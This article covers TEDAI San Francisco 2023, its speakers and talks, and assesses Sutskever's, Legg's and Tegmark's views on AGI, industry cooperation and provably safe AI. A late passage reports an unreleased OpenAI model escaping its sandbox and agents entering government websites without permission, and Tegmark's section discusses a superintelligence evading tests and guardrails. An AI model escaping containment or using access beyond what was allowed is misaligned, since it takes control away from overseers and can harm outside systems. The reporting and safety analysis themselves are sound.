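# TEDAI San Francisco 2023, TED's first conference on AI

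## How the conference was organised, who spoke and which talks were published

TEDAI San Francisco 2023, held on 17 and 18 October 2023, was the first conference on artificial intelligence organised by TED, an American organisation known for short filmed lectures. A nonprofit foundation owns TED, which began in 1984 as a meeting on technology, entertainment and design. By 2023 its subjects ranged from science and business to education and the arts, and TED (2023) counted more than 3,000 independently run TEDx events a year besides its own conferences. It publishes hundreds of talks on its website, TED.com, where far more people watch a talk than could fit in the hall.

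The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 explains the conference's timing. OpenAI's program answers questions and writes text in reply to ordinary language, and anybody could use a version of it for free. Markus Dücker, who attended the conference, recalled in *Insights from TED's first AI conference* (2024) that people first played with ChatGPT, asking for poems, jokes and homework, and then began arguing about safety, regulation, jobs and the power of the large technology companies.

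Much of that argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, used almost the same definition at the conference, according to a newsletter by the cardiologist Eric Topol, who also spoke there. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. People often confuse the two, as Dücker does in summarising one of the talks, but someone can expect AGI soon and still doubt that superintelligence will follow quickly. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described it more grimly at another TED conference six months before TEDAI, as shaping a powerful artificial mind so that it does not kill everyone (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer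 Yudkowsky*).

### The AI session at TED2023

That earlier conference was TED2023, TED's main annual meeting, which ran in Vancouver from 17 to 21 April. Gary Marcus (2024) wrote in *TED, AI, and the test of time* that 2023 was the first year AI was a central focus at TED. He was one of six people who spoke about AI in a single session. The others were Yudkowsky, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the computer scientist Yejin Choi, Sal Khan of the teaching site Khan Academy, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

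In one of Brockman's demonstrations, ChatGPT suggested a meal, produced a picture of it, added the ingredients to a shopping list on the grocery service Instacart and posted the list on Twitter, according to Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023). Khan showed a tutor built on OpenAI's technology that could question pupils in the Socratic manner or, Cool Hunting noted, hold a conversation as Fitzgerald's Gatsby. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a global regulatory body for AI, and systems that combine ChatGPT's statistical power with a more trustworthy logic-based method. Yudkowsky had six minutes and no slides, and had learned only on the previous Friday that he would speak. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, told the audience that he had wanted an even more urgent voice in the discussion, according to the trade publication MediaPost.

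Wang gave his talk, "War, AI and the new global arms race", at this session in April, not at TEDAI. It is easy to mistake for a TEDAI talk because the podcast TED Tech issued it on 20 October 2023, the same week as the San Francisco conference.

In *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race*, Wang (2023) argued that the United States was already behind in military AI. He grew up in Los Alamos, where both his parents were scientists at the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and he concluded from that history that the country quickest to adopt a new technology in its military wins. He said China led in computer vision, was following quickly in language models, and spent ten times as large a share of its military budget on AI as the United States did. The American budget is much larger, so the gap in dollars is narrower. Wang said American forces discard or mislay most of the data their equipment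 collects, although internet data alone cannot train a military system. He also blamed American technology companies for treating government work as taboo. He cited Ukraine as proof that war had changed. Before the invasion, Russia had spent roughly $65 billion on its military against Ukraine's $6 billion, and had over 900,000 troops against 200,000, yet Ukraine held out with drones, AI-based targeting and image analysis. His own company had run a damage-assessment algorithm over more than 2,000 square kilometres, mainly in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Dnipro, and had identified over 370,000 structures. He predicted that AI would be the dominant force in warfare within ten years. Ukraine is weaker evidence than he claimed, because he mentioned Javelin missiles alongside AI and did not separate their effects. His company also sells the kind of data work he recommended.

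### Two days in San Francisco

TED announced the San Francisco event on 28 September. Anderson co-hosted it, and Sam and Walter De Brouwer curated and organised it in collaboration with TED. Topol credits Sam De Brouwer, working with Anderson, with putting it together. Anderson said that covering AI had become the most important part of TED's mission for the foreseeable future, and promised to give "full voice to the skeptical and the worried" alongside the displays of new technology. The partners included the chipmaker Intel, the accounting firm PwC, the law firm Foley & Lardner and Arizona's economic development agency.

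All the formal talks fell on 17 October, which is why Dücker describes TEDAI as a one-day conference. The setting was the Herbst Theatre, where representatives of 50 countries signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, and Dücker, for one, thought the parallel with the AI safety debate a fitting one. He counted more than thirty talks. The organisers had sorted them into four blocks:

- Intelligence & Scale
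- Synthetics & Realities
- Autonomy & Dependence
- Art & Storytelling

On 18 October the conference moved to Shack15, a club for technology founders, for panels and workshops. Shack15 ran that day with Cerebral Valley, a community of AI start-ups, and named the computer scientists Stephen Wolfram and Pedro Domingos among the participants (SHACK15, 2023). The two hosts had also held a hackathon there the weekend before the conference, where 200 participants built 31 projects in 24 hours using AI models that synthesise speech or interpret video.

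### Announced speakers and actual speakers

In September, TED named 34 speakers and performers. It listed more than twenty of them under a company or an investment fund, and the rest were a handful of academics and a few artists.

TED's recordings and the accounts of Topol and Dücker confirm that nineteen of the 34 announced speakers gave talks. Five more have talks on TED.com or its podcast that probably come from the conference. The best known of the ten still unconfirmed is Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. Neither Topol nor Dücker mentions her, and TED released no talk of hers from the event in the last months of 2023. She may have withdrawn, or she may have spoken without a recording being published. The investor Rob Toews, Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit and Kevin Scott of Microsoft also spoke, though TED had not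 announced them in September.

Neither TED nor Topol makes clear whether Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, spoke on stage. TED gives the recording date of his talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI* (Sutskever, 2023), as 17 October 2023, the day of the conference. Topol remembers one passage drawing much laughter, but the audience could have been watching him on a screen.

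### The talks on TED.com

TED released four of the talks in October and November 2023. It added six in December and another seven before the end of the year, bringing the total to at least 17 talks labelled TEDAI 2023.

| Speaker | Talk | Released | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | How to keep AI under control | Oct 2023 | 12:06 |
| Stephen Wolfram | How to think computationally about AI, the universe and everything | Oct 2023 | 17:57 |
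| Liv Boeree | The dark side of competition in AI | Nov 2023 | 11:59 |
| Ilya Sutskever | The exciting, perilous journey toward AGI | Nov 2023 | 12:20 |
| Eric Topol | Can AI catch what doctors miss? | Dec 2023 | 14:02 |
| Rob Toews | AI's single point of failure | Dec 2023 | 11:30 |
| Shane Legg and Chris Anderson | The transformative potential of AGI | Dec 2023 | 16:07 |
| Cathie Wood | Why AI will spark exponential economic growth | Dec 2023 | 14:37 |
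| Reid Hoffman and Kevin Scott | The evolution of AI | Dec 2023 | 23:12 |
| Heather Meeker | Why we need open-source AI | Dec 2023 | 8:39 |
| Harrison Chase | The magical AI assistants of the future — and the engineering behind them | Dec 2023 | 7:54 |
| Rajeev Ronanki | For future AI, the prompt is you | Dec 2023 | 10:15 |
| Pelonomi Moiloa | How AI can keep disappearing languages alive | Dec 2023 | 10:21 |
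| Edo Liberty | How does long-term memory work in AI? | Dec 2023 | 10:48 |
| Amjad Masad (Replit) | How AI can help you turn an idea into the next great app | Dec 2023 | 10:04 |
| Oak Felder | Will AI replace musicians? | Dec 2023 | 11:35 |
| Walter De Brouwer | How AI is learning what it means to be human | Dec 2023 | 10:18 |

Ten of the 17 talks run for less than twelve minutes, which is enough time to make a claim and give an example or two, but seldom to answer objections.

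Andrew Ng, a founder of the teaching site Coursera, opened the conference with a case for more AI, and Percy Liang of Stanford called for openness in how companies build it. Dücker still listed both recordings as unreleased on 14 January 2024, but TED has since published them. Ng's recording is certainly from the conference, because the organisers' speaker page, TEDAI's *Andrew Ng*, gives its title, "AI isn't the Problem — It's the Solution", and Ng linked to the 12-minute recording in his letter *The world needs more intelligence*. *Why AI is humanity's mirror* (Socher, 2023) is also labelled TEDAI 2023. In it, Richard Socher of the search company You.com describes AI's progress as a reflection of human ingenuity and human flaws.

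For some other recordings the event is a matter of inference. The Nvidia researcher Jim Fan (2024), in *The next grand challenge for AI*, proposed a "foundation agent", a single model that could master skills in video games, drones and humanoid robots alike; the talk reached the podcast TED Talks Daily on 9 February 2024, but a podcast date proves little about the venue, as Wang's case shows. TED's summaries of four more talks name no event:

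- the investor Sarah Guo on finding opportunities in AI
- the lawyer Max Sills on negotiating with AI-powered systems
- Yohei Nakajima on BabyAGI, his open-source autonomous agent
- the magician Robert Strong with a comic version of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

TED had announced Fan and these four for San Francisco, so TEDAI 2023 is the likely source. The case is weaker for Kylan Gibbs, who demonstrated an AI character named Caleb, because he was not on the September list. Aviv Regev of the biotechnology company Genentech certainly spoke, on what she calls a "lab in a loop" for the life sciences. Topol heard her talk, which TED had not posted when he wrote.

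Toews spoke about AI's dependence on one chipmaker. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design advanced chips but do not make them. Three firms can make them (TSMC, Samsung and Intel), but only TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does so at scale. Toews said that nearly all of the chips come from a single facility in Taiwan, where many analysts expect a war within the decade. A war there could therefore stop progress towards AGI.

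Other speakers focused more on products and crafts. Chase explained the engineering behind AI assistants, Liberty explained how AI systems can hold long-term memories, and Masad described how a person might turn an idea into a working app. Moiloa wanted AI to help keep disappearing languages in use. Ronanki thought the user would become the prompt, and Felder, a music producer, asked whether AI would replace musicians. De Brouwer argued that AGI needs a model of what it is to be human, which it could find in the stories people tell. In *The evolution of AI*, Hoffman and Scott (2023) discussed what changes once people can direct a computer in the language they already speak. Their session included a live demonstration of Pi, a conversational assistant from Hoffman's company Inflection AI.

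### Checking the facts, and the debate that did not happen

Topol's account of what TED required of him at least partly explains the slow release. He had been through fact-checking at the *New Yorker*, which has a reputation for being the strictest in the trade, and found TED's more demanding. TED wanted the full text of nearly every work he cited, more than 25 in all. It rejected the one preprint among them, so he supplied a published version. He also had to pay for a journal's permission to show a slide that already included the citation. TED's lawyers refused to let him show a photograph of a boy whose mother had typed his symptoms into ChatGPT and found his diagnosis, a hidden form of spina bifida. Millions had seen the boy on television, but the lawyers required the family's consent and Topol had no way to reach them. He concluded that the process was good for viewers and, in places,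 unreasonable towards speakers.

His medical talk was full of citations, and fact-checking is most effective on talks like that. A fact-checker can't ask for a reference that supports a forecast of AGI, so a viewer may reasonably trust the studies in a TEDAI talk more than the predictions.

Topol also complained about the format. He saw the day as a contest between effective accelerationism, whose followers want AI developed at full speed, and effective altruism, an older movement many of whose members worry about AI safety. Ng was optimistic about AI, while the physicist Max Tegmark was alarmed. Topol was glad to hear both but would have liked them to discuss the matter together instead of in separate talks. Dücker, who was in the audience, minded less because he found it interesting to compare the speakers' arguments for himself. Judging by the recordings at least, Topol's view is the stronger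 one, because a speaker alone on a stage can choose which objections to answer. Among the published talks, *The transformative potential of AGI* (Legg and Anderson, 2023) comes closest to cross-examination, but even there Legg answered questions from Anderson, the host, and not from a rival in the field.

### Later editions

TEDAI San Francisco returned to the Herbst Theatre on 22 and 23 October 2024. The speakers announced in Endeavor's *TEDAI San Francisco* included Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-author of the paper that introduced the design behind modern language models, and Noam Brown of OpenAI. Ars Technica judged that the conversation had turned from existential debate to immediate problems. That fits the sessions advertised by Foley & Lardner, again a partner, which covered health care, business, defence and changes in the workforce. The neuroscientist Surya Ganguli still took up a basic question,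 asking for a new science of intelligence in a talk that was on TED.com by February 2025, Stanford's *Can AI match the human brain?* (2025). TED also added a sister event, TEDAI Vienna, curated by Alina Nikolaou. For 2025 the De Brouwers again organised two days of talks and panels in San Francisco, and TEDAI San Francisco advertised more than 1,000 attendees, 68 per cent of them founders, investors or senior executives. It is uncertain whether there was a 2026 edition. In September 2026 the conference menu on TED's *Speakers* page listed TED2027 and TEDNext 2027 but not TEDAI. However, those are TED's flagship meetings, and a special event could have gone ahead without being listed.

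## Ilya Sutskever and Shane Legg on the arrival of AGI

The speakers Sutskever and Legg helped lead research at companies that were trying to build AGI. Legg was chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, the name his laboratory took after a merger within Google that April. Both thought AGI was coming, and Topol noticed that both were by then working mostly on safety. Sutskever offered the audience a reason to expect a good outcome, and Legg predicted when AGI would arrive.

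### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever began by describing AI as "nothing but digital brains inside large computers". He meant artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple units whose connections change during training, somewhat like the connections between neurons. He said every interesting AI his listeners had seen was based on this idea. That is true of ChatGPT but not of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mostly by searching through possible moves.

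He gave three reasons for entering the field. At five or six, he was struck and almost disturbed by the fact that he was himself and was experiencing things, and he later hoped that an intelligent computer might teach people something about consciousness. As a young teenager in the late 1990s, he was also curious about how intelligence worked, and had the impression that science did not know. Finally, he thought AI would have enormous effects if it made progress, though he could not tell whether it would.

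Sutskever conceded that digital brains in 2023 were far less capable than biological ones, and that anyone who talked to a chatbot soon found strange gaps. He considered this temporary. He defined AGI by its ability to learn, as AI that people can teach to do anything any person can do.

Sutskever's example was a doctor, and Topol remembers the audience laughing at this part of the talk. Sutskever said that patients wait months for a short appointment with a doctor who can know only part of medicine, and then receive a large bill. An AGI doctor would know all the medical literature, have billions of hours of clinical experience, and be cheap and always available. He said people would look back on the health care of 2023 as they now look back on sixteenth-century dentistry.

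Sutskever then turned to the dangers, saying that every good use of AGI would have a bad counterpart. An AGI could also work on the next generation of AGI, and he compared the result to a faster Industrial Revolution. A very powerful AGI might even "want to go rogue", since it would be an agent with aims of its own. OpenAI was doing research so that its AI would never want to, but Sutskever pointed out that many other laboratories were also building AGI and were not bound by OpenAI's precautions.

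Sutskever drew hope from a change in how people see AI. A year earlier, only enthusiasts had thought that computers would become more intelligent than people. He argued that as models improved, more people, including those who run AI companies, would experience AI's power for themselves and understand how much trepidation was appropriate. They would then act "in an unprecedentedly collaborative way out of their own self-interest". Competitors would share technical information to make their AI safe, and governments might do the same.

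Sutskever's argument is weakest in claiming that fear would lead to collaboration. A company that comes to believe AGI will be dramatic has more reason to be careful, but also more reason to want to be first, especially if it considers itself more responsible than its rivals. Sutskever did not explain why caution would outweigh the desire to be first. Boeree argued at the same conference that competition overrides such good intentions.

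Sutskever had recently supported firmer measures. In May 2023 he, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. They also suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year, with an international body to back the agreement. In the TED talk, he proposed no such body and relied on self-interest alone.

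### The Frontier Model Forum and the charter

Sutskever offered two pieces of evidence that the collaboration had started. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had set up in July 2023 to support safety research and share good practice. The forum was a fair sign of intent, but it had had little time to do anything. It was less than three months old when he spoke, and it did not name its first executive director until the following week.

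His other evidence was a promise OpenAI published in 2018. As he described it, if OpenAI were "very, very close to AGI" and some other company were far ahead, then "rather than compete with them, we will help them out".

The promise in OpenAI's charter is narrower. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we ...", OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Case-by-case agreements would set the details, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

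| | Charter | Sutskever's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Whom OpenAI would help | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project | Some other company |
| How far ahead it must be | Close to AGI before OpenAI is | Far ahead of OpenAI |
| When | Typically, a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years | When AGI is very close |
| What AGI means | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | AI that people can teach to do anything a person can do |

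The most important omissions are the adjectives "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival met those descriptions, so it could decline to help any company it distrusted. Those are also the companies whose race for AGI would worry it most. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it believed safety advocacy alone would not be enough. If OpenAI succeeds, no other project will get close to AGI first, and the promise will never take effect.

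OpenAI has since said less about stepping aside. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, does not include the promise. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* called this a "180-degree shift", which is too strong. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Still, working with a rival for a time is a much smaller concession than giving up the race to it.

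No company appears to have invoked the charter's promise or any promise like it.

### Altman's removal and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive on 17 November, a month after the conference. TED put the video of Sutskever's talk on YouTube on 20 November. Its description of the talk opened by mentioning the "management shakeup" that had followed it.

Sutskever was one of four directors on the six-member board who voted to remove Altman, and he told him on a video call. The board said publicly only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote on 20 November that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

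In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. If so, he was already considering it when he praised OpenAI's cooperative spirit at TED. He also testified that, the weekend after the removal, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which he opposed. Anthropic was not far ahead in 2023, so OpenAI's charter did not require a merger, but his opposition suggests how hard he would have found it to join a competitor.

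On 2 November 2023, between the TED talk and the removal, the Guardian released a short film, transcribed as *Ilya the AI scientist shaping the world*. It uses conversations with Sutskever that the film-maker recorded between 2016 and 2019. In them, he predicts that AI will solve disease and poverty but make fake news "a million times worse". The film sounds darker than the TED talk, but the recordings are too old to be good evidence of his mood that autumn.

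Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company soon disbanded the team he had co-led, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), another laboratory trying to build superintelligence, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SSI has had a single goal and a single product from the start, and avoids frequent releases so that it can "scale in peace". In 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had neither revenue nor a product. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the money it had raised by August 2026 at $7 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that it would get Nvidia's newest computing platform. In August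 an SSI investor hinted that an important new model was close, and many people took him to mean SSI's, but no release seems to have followed by the start of December.

Sutskever still expects AI to match people at everything. He told graduates at the University of Toronto in June 2025 that the day would come "when AI will do all the things that we can do", a line that Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted in *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*. He has become more doubtful about how AI will get there. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which laboratories improved their models mainly by adding data and computing power. He said more scaling would still help, but he no longer expected leaps from it, because models generalise much worse than people do. He thought a system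 that learns as well as a human was five to twenty years away.

In that interview he also returned to his TED claim, counting some joint work by OpenAI and Anthropic as a first small step of the kind he had predicted. He said that AI did not yet feel powerful to the people building it because it made so many mistakes, and that once it did feel powerful, they would become much more paranoid about safety. This still seems to be his fullest public statement on the subject, as he said little in 2026.

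### Cooperation and competition since 2023

Something close to the collaboration Sutskever had predicted took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic, direct competitors, agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but were also wrong more often. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, who by then included Amazon and Meta, had also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

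Even so, only weeks before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, except for safety testing, because OpenAI's engineers were violating Anthropic's terms. The two companies could cooperate on safety while competing over everything else, but the tests covered models already on the market and did not delay any releases.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping training and testing for its most capable models. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the company was also holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the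 model had become more persistent in completing its tasks and "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

Sutskever had expected the visible power of AI to change how companies behave. The pauses instead followed visible failures, in which agents left their sandboxes and entered government websites without permission. The agents don't appear to have wanted to go rogue in Sutskever's sense, since Jain describes a model that pursued its assigned task too hard. Sutskever's prediction fits these events better if it includes people becoming cautious after accidents as well as after impressive demonstrations.

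OpenAI also paused on its own. At a staff meeting that September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would join, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought it would be difficult to reach an agreement. Around the same time, OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model was straining its computers. Altman argued that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He supported shared standards and independent auditors, though Kanchwala noted in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman did not mean stopping AI when he spoke of pacing it. By the end of November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer flagship models.

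OpenAI had been asking for common rules since at least November 2025, when *AI progress and recommendations* proposed that the leading laboratories agree on safety principles and share their research. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold.

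They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little computation, but laboratories can compare scores only if they use the same text. The score also cannot be used to predict whether a model will leave its sandbox.

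This is the closest any company has come to Sutskever's prediction, and it clearly serves OpenAI's own interests. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which implies that rivals kept working while OpenAI stopped. Shared limits would spread that disadvantage among competitors. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In their post, Altman and Brockman also defended commercial competition as a source of progress and a guard against concentrated power. So far competitors have cooperated where they gave up little, and OpenAI was alone in making the one larger sacrifice on this record, the September pause.

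### Legg's forecast

In his conversation with Anderson, Legg used "AGI" to mean a system that can do "all the cognitive tasks that people can do". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security. Legg, whom Topol credits with coining it, suggested it later, in the early 2000s, for the title of a book, and helped to make it popular.

Legg told Anderson that he still gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, close to the forecast he published on his blog in 2009. That forecast was a probability curve, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. A long tail of late dates pulled the average above the midpoint, so his 50 per cent mark then was nearer 2027. He first published the forecast before DeepMind existed, so it can't have begun as publicity for the company. He explained his reasons at greater length that month in Dwarkesh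 Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially, and researchers to find algorithms to exploit them.

Legg was much less certain what would follow the arrival of AGI, which he thought could bring a golden age or badly destabilise society. He said he would use "a magic wand to slow things down" if he had one, but he did not. The remark counts against Sutskever's argument. Legg had understood how dramatic AGI might be for longer than almost anyone, and he helped run one of the few companies whose restraint would have mattered, yet he still believed he could not slow the field down.

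Legg's latest numerical forecast seems to be in Google DeepMind's December podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). He gave a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, while full AGI can do everything human minds have achieved, including the work of exceptional scientists and artists. His date is therefore unchanged, but it may now refer to a less capable system. If "all the cognitive tasks that people can do" meant everything that any person can do, he has moved that goal into the 2030s, but if he meant what an ordinary person can do, his forecast is the same. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his company said in September 2026 that AGI was close. Because Legg works there, he has better information than most forecasters but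 also a stake in whether AGI is near.

By late 2026, Legg's forecast of an even chance by 2028 was close to the trigger in OpenAI's charter, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". His employer, Google DeepMind, is one of OpenAI's main competitors. For the charter's promise to apply, OpenAI would have to accept his estimate, agree that minimal AGI could do most economically valuable work, and judge that Google DeepMind was both safety-conscious and ahead.

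## Max Tegmark, Stephen Wolfram and Liv Boeree on control and competition

Legg told Anderson that he would slow AI down if he could. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already tried. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Andrew Ng opposed the proposal. A six-month pause beginning when the letter was published would have ended a few weeks before the conference.

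### Tegmark's case for provable safety

At TEDAI, Tegmark returned to a warning about superintelligence that he had given in a TED talk five years earlier. According to Video Highlight's *How to Keep AI Under Control*, he said that events had gone even worse than he had feared and that governments had done little to regulate AI companies. He expected AI to match people at every cognitive task, perhaps within a few years, and noted that some experts thought superintelligence would follow soon afterwards. He also quoted people building AI, including Altman, who had spoken of "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

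Tegmark thought the companies had no convincing plan for dealing with this. They mostly tested their models for dangerous behaviour and added guardrails. Tests can find only the behaviour that testers think to look for, and a superintelligent adversary would search for whatever they had missed. He wanted systems that people could prove safe.

He also argued that most of the benefits people want from AI do not require superintelligence, so he would pause the race towards it and keep the rest of AI. In Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he compared this to medicine, where a ban on human cloning has not stopped anyone from getting a vaccine. The comparison works well for narrow tools but less well for Sutskever's AGI doctor, which would know all of medicine and which Tegmark would presumably have to replace with several more limited systems.

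The argument assumes that control will take longer to work out than superintelligence will take to build, which Tegmark still believed in 2025. It does not depend on an exact date. Tegmark told The World in *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) that estimates for closing AI's remaining gaps with human ability ranged from two to ten years, and that he was humble about the timing.

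### From a trained network to a checked proof

His proposal relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a machine-checked proof, that a program meets a stated specification. It has four steps:

1. Train a neural network until it performs the task well.
2. Have another AI study the network and rewrite what it learned as ordinary, readable code.
3. Write a specification, an exact statement of what the code must and must not do.
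4. Have an AI search for a proof that the code meets the specification, and have a simple program check the proof.

People then run the code instead of the neural network. In *Provably safe systems*, a paper published the month before the conference, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that neural networks are unusually good at learning but have no special advantage after that. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the code and the proof, because a proof is easy to check even when it is extremely hard to find. The AI must never write the proof checker, which takes only about 300 lines of Python for one proof language.

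Tegmark demonstrated the steps on addition. His group trained a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one item at a time and carries information forward, to add binary numbers. Binary numbers use only the digits 0 and 1, so 3 is 11 and 4 is 100. The network learned to add perfectly, but nobody could see how. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the group's full account of the method, reports that the network's internal states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two binary digits, here the digit to write down and the digit to carry.

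Their software turned this into a short Python program that starts with the rightmost digits. At each position it looks at the two digits and the carry. It writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two of them are. For 3 + 1, or 11 + 01, it works like this:

| Position from the right | Digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
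| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 100, or 4 in decimal. Training had led the network to the same method children learn at school. The researchers then translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it correctly adds any binary numbers. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many numbers.

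In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk he gave that December, Tegmark (2023) called the demonstration a toy example. The extraction was automatic, but Michaud and colleagues did the Dafny work by hand. Everybody also already knows the right specification for addition, though even there the details matter. The Python version stops after ten binary digits and discards any final carry, so it would add 1 to 1,023 and get 0. That is wrong if the specification asks for ordinary addition, but correct if it asks for ten-digit arithmetic that wraps round, as computer arithmetic often does.

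Michaud and colleagues tried the extraction method on 62 small tasks, and it solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, which they asked to write a program from examples, solved 30. The extraction method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo could not, and neither solved another 19. The method worked for binary addition but failed at addition in bases 3 to 7. Some networks were too noisy for the software to recover exact rules, and others stored information as continuous quantities when the software was looking for whole numbers or bits. The researchers had also left out every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. These networks were tiny, with at most 81 numbers in their internal state, so the results provide little evidence about whether anyone could extract the knowledge in a large language model.

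In another talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) suggested that the problem might get easier as AI improves. A cat cannot express any of its knowledge as code and a person can express a modest part, and he conjectured that a superintelligent network could express much more. If so, the method would work best on the systems that most need it. But it would require first building a network that might be dangerous, a difficulty Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged in 2023.

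### What a proof can cover

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend proofs from software to the physical world. Chips would run only code that carried a proof of safety, and DNA synthesisers and drones would accept only instructions with such a proof. A terrorist trying to release a virus would then fail at every stage, from designing it to spreading it.

They called this the only path to controllable AGI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AGI may find it. This reasoning is sound for a computer treated as a mathematical object. But a system could be safe even if nobody has found a proof, since the proof may exist and be too long to find. The argument also applies to a real machine only if the machine matches the mathematical object.

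Critics had attacked that assumption before. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that "provably safe" AGI was feasible. He argued that a proof about a real machine rests on current physics and could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. The paper also argues that nobody can give mathematical guarantees for a fallible system that adapts to an unknown environment.

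Tegmark and Omohundro listed problems that remain open, including how to measure the error when a mathematical model stands in for a physical device and how to build sensors that an attacker cannot fool. They proposed starting with specifications that are easy to write, such as a rule that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. They also asked critics to explain how any other approach could guarantee success.

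That reply is persuasive for computer security but much less so for the DNA synthesiser. A machine can provably reject every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but a new pathogen would not be on the list, and "harmless to people" has no exact definition that a program could check without a model of human biology. That December, Tegmark asked for somewhat less than proof when he said AGI should be illegal without "quantitative safety bounds at least". That standard fits his comparison with medicines better than proof does, because regulators approve drugs on statistical evidence.

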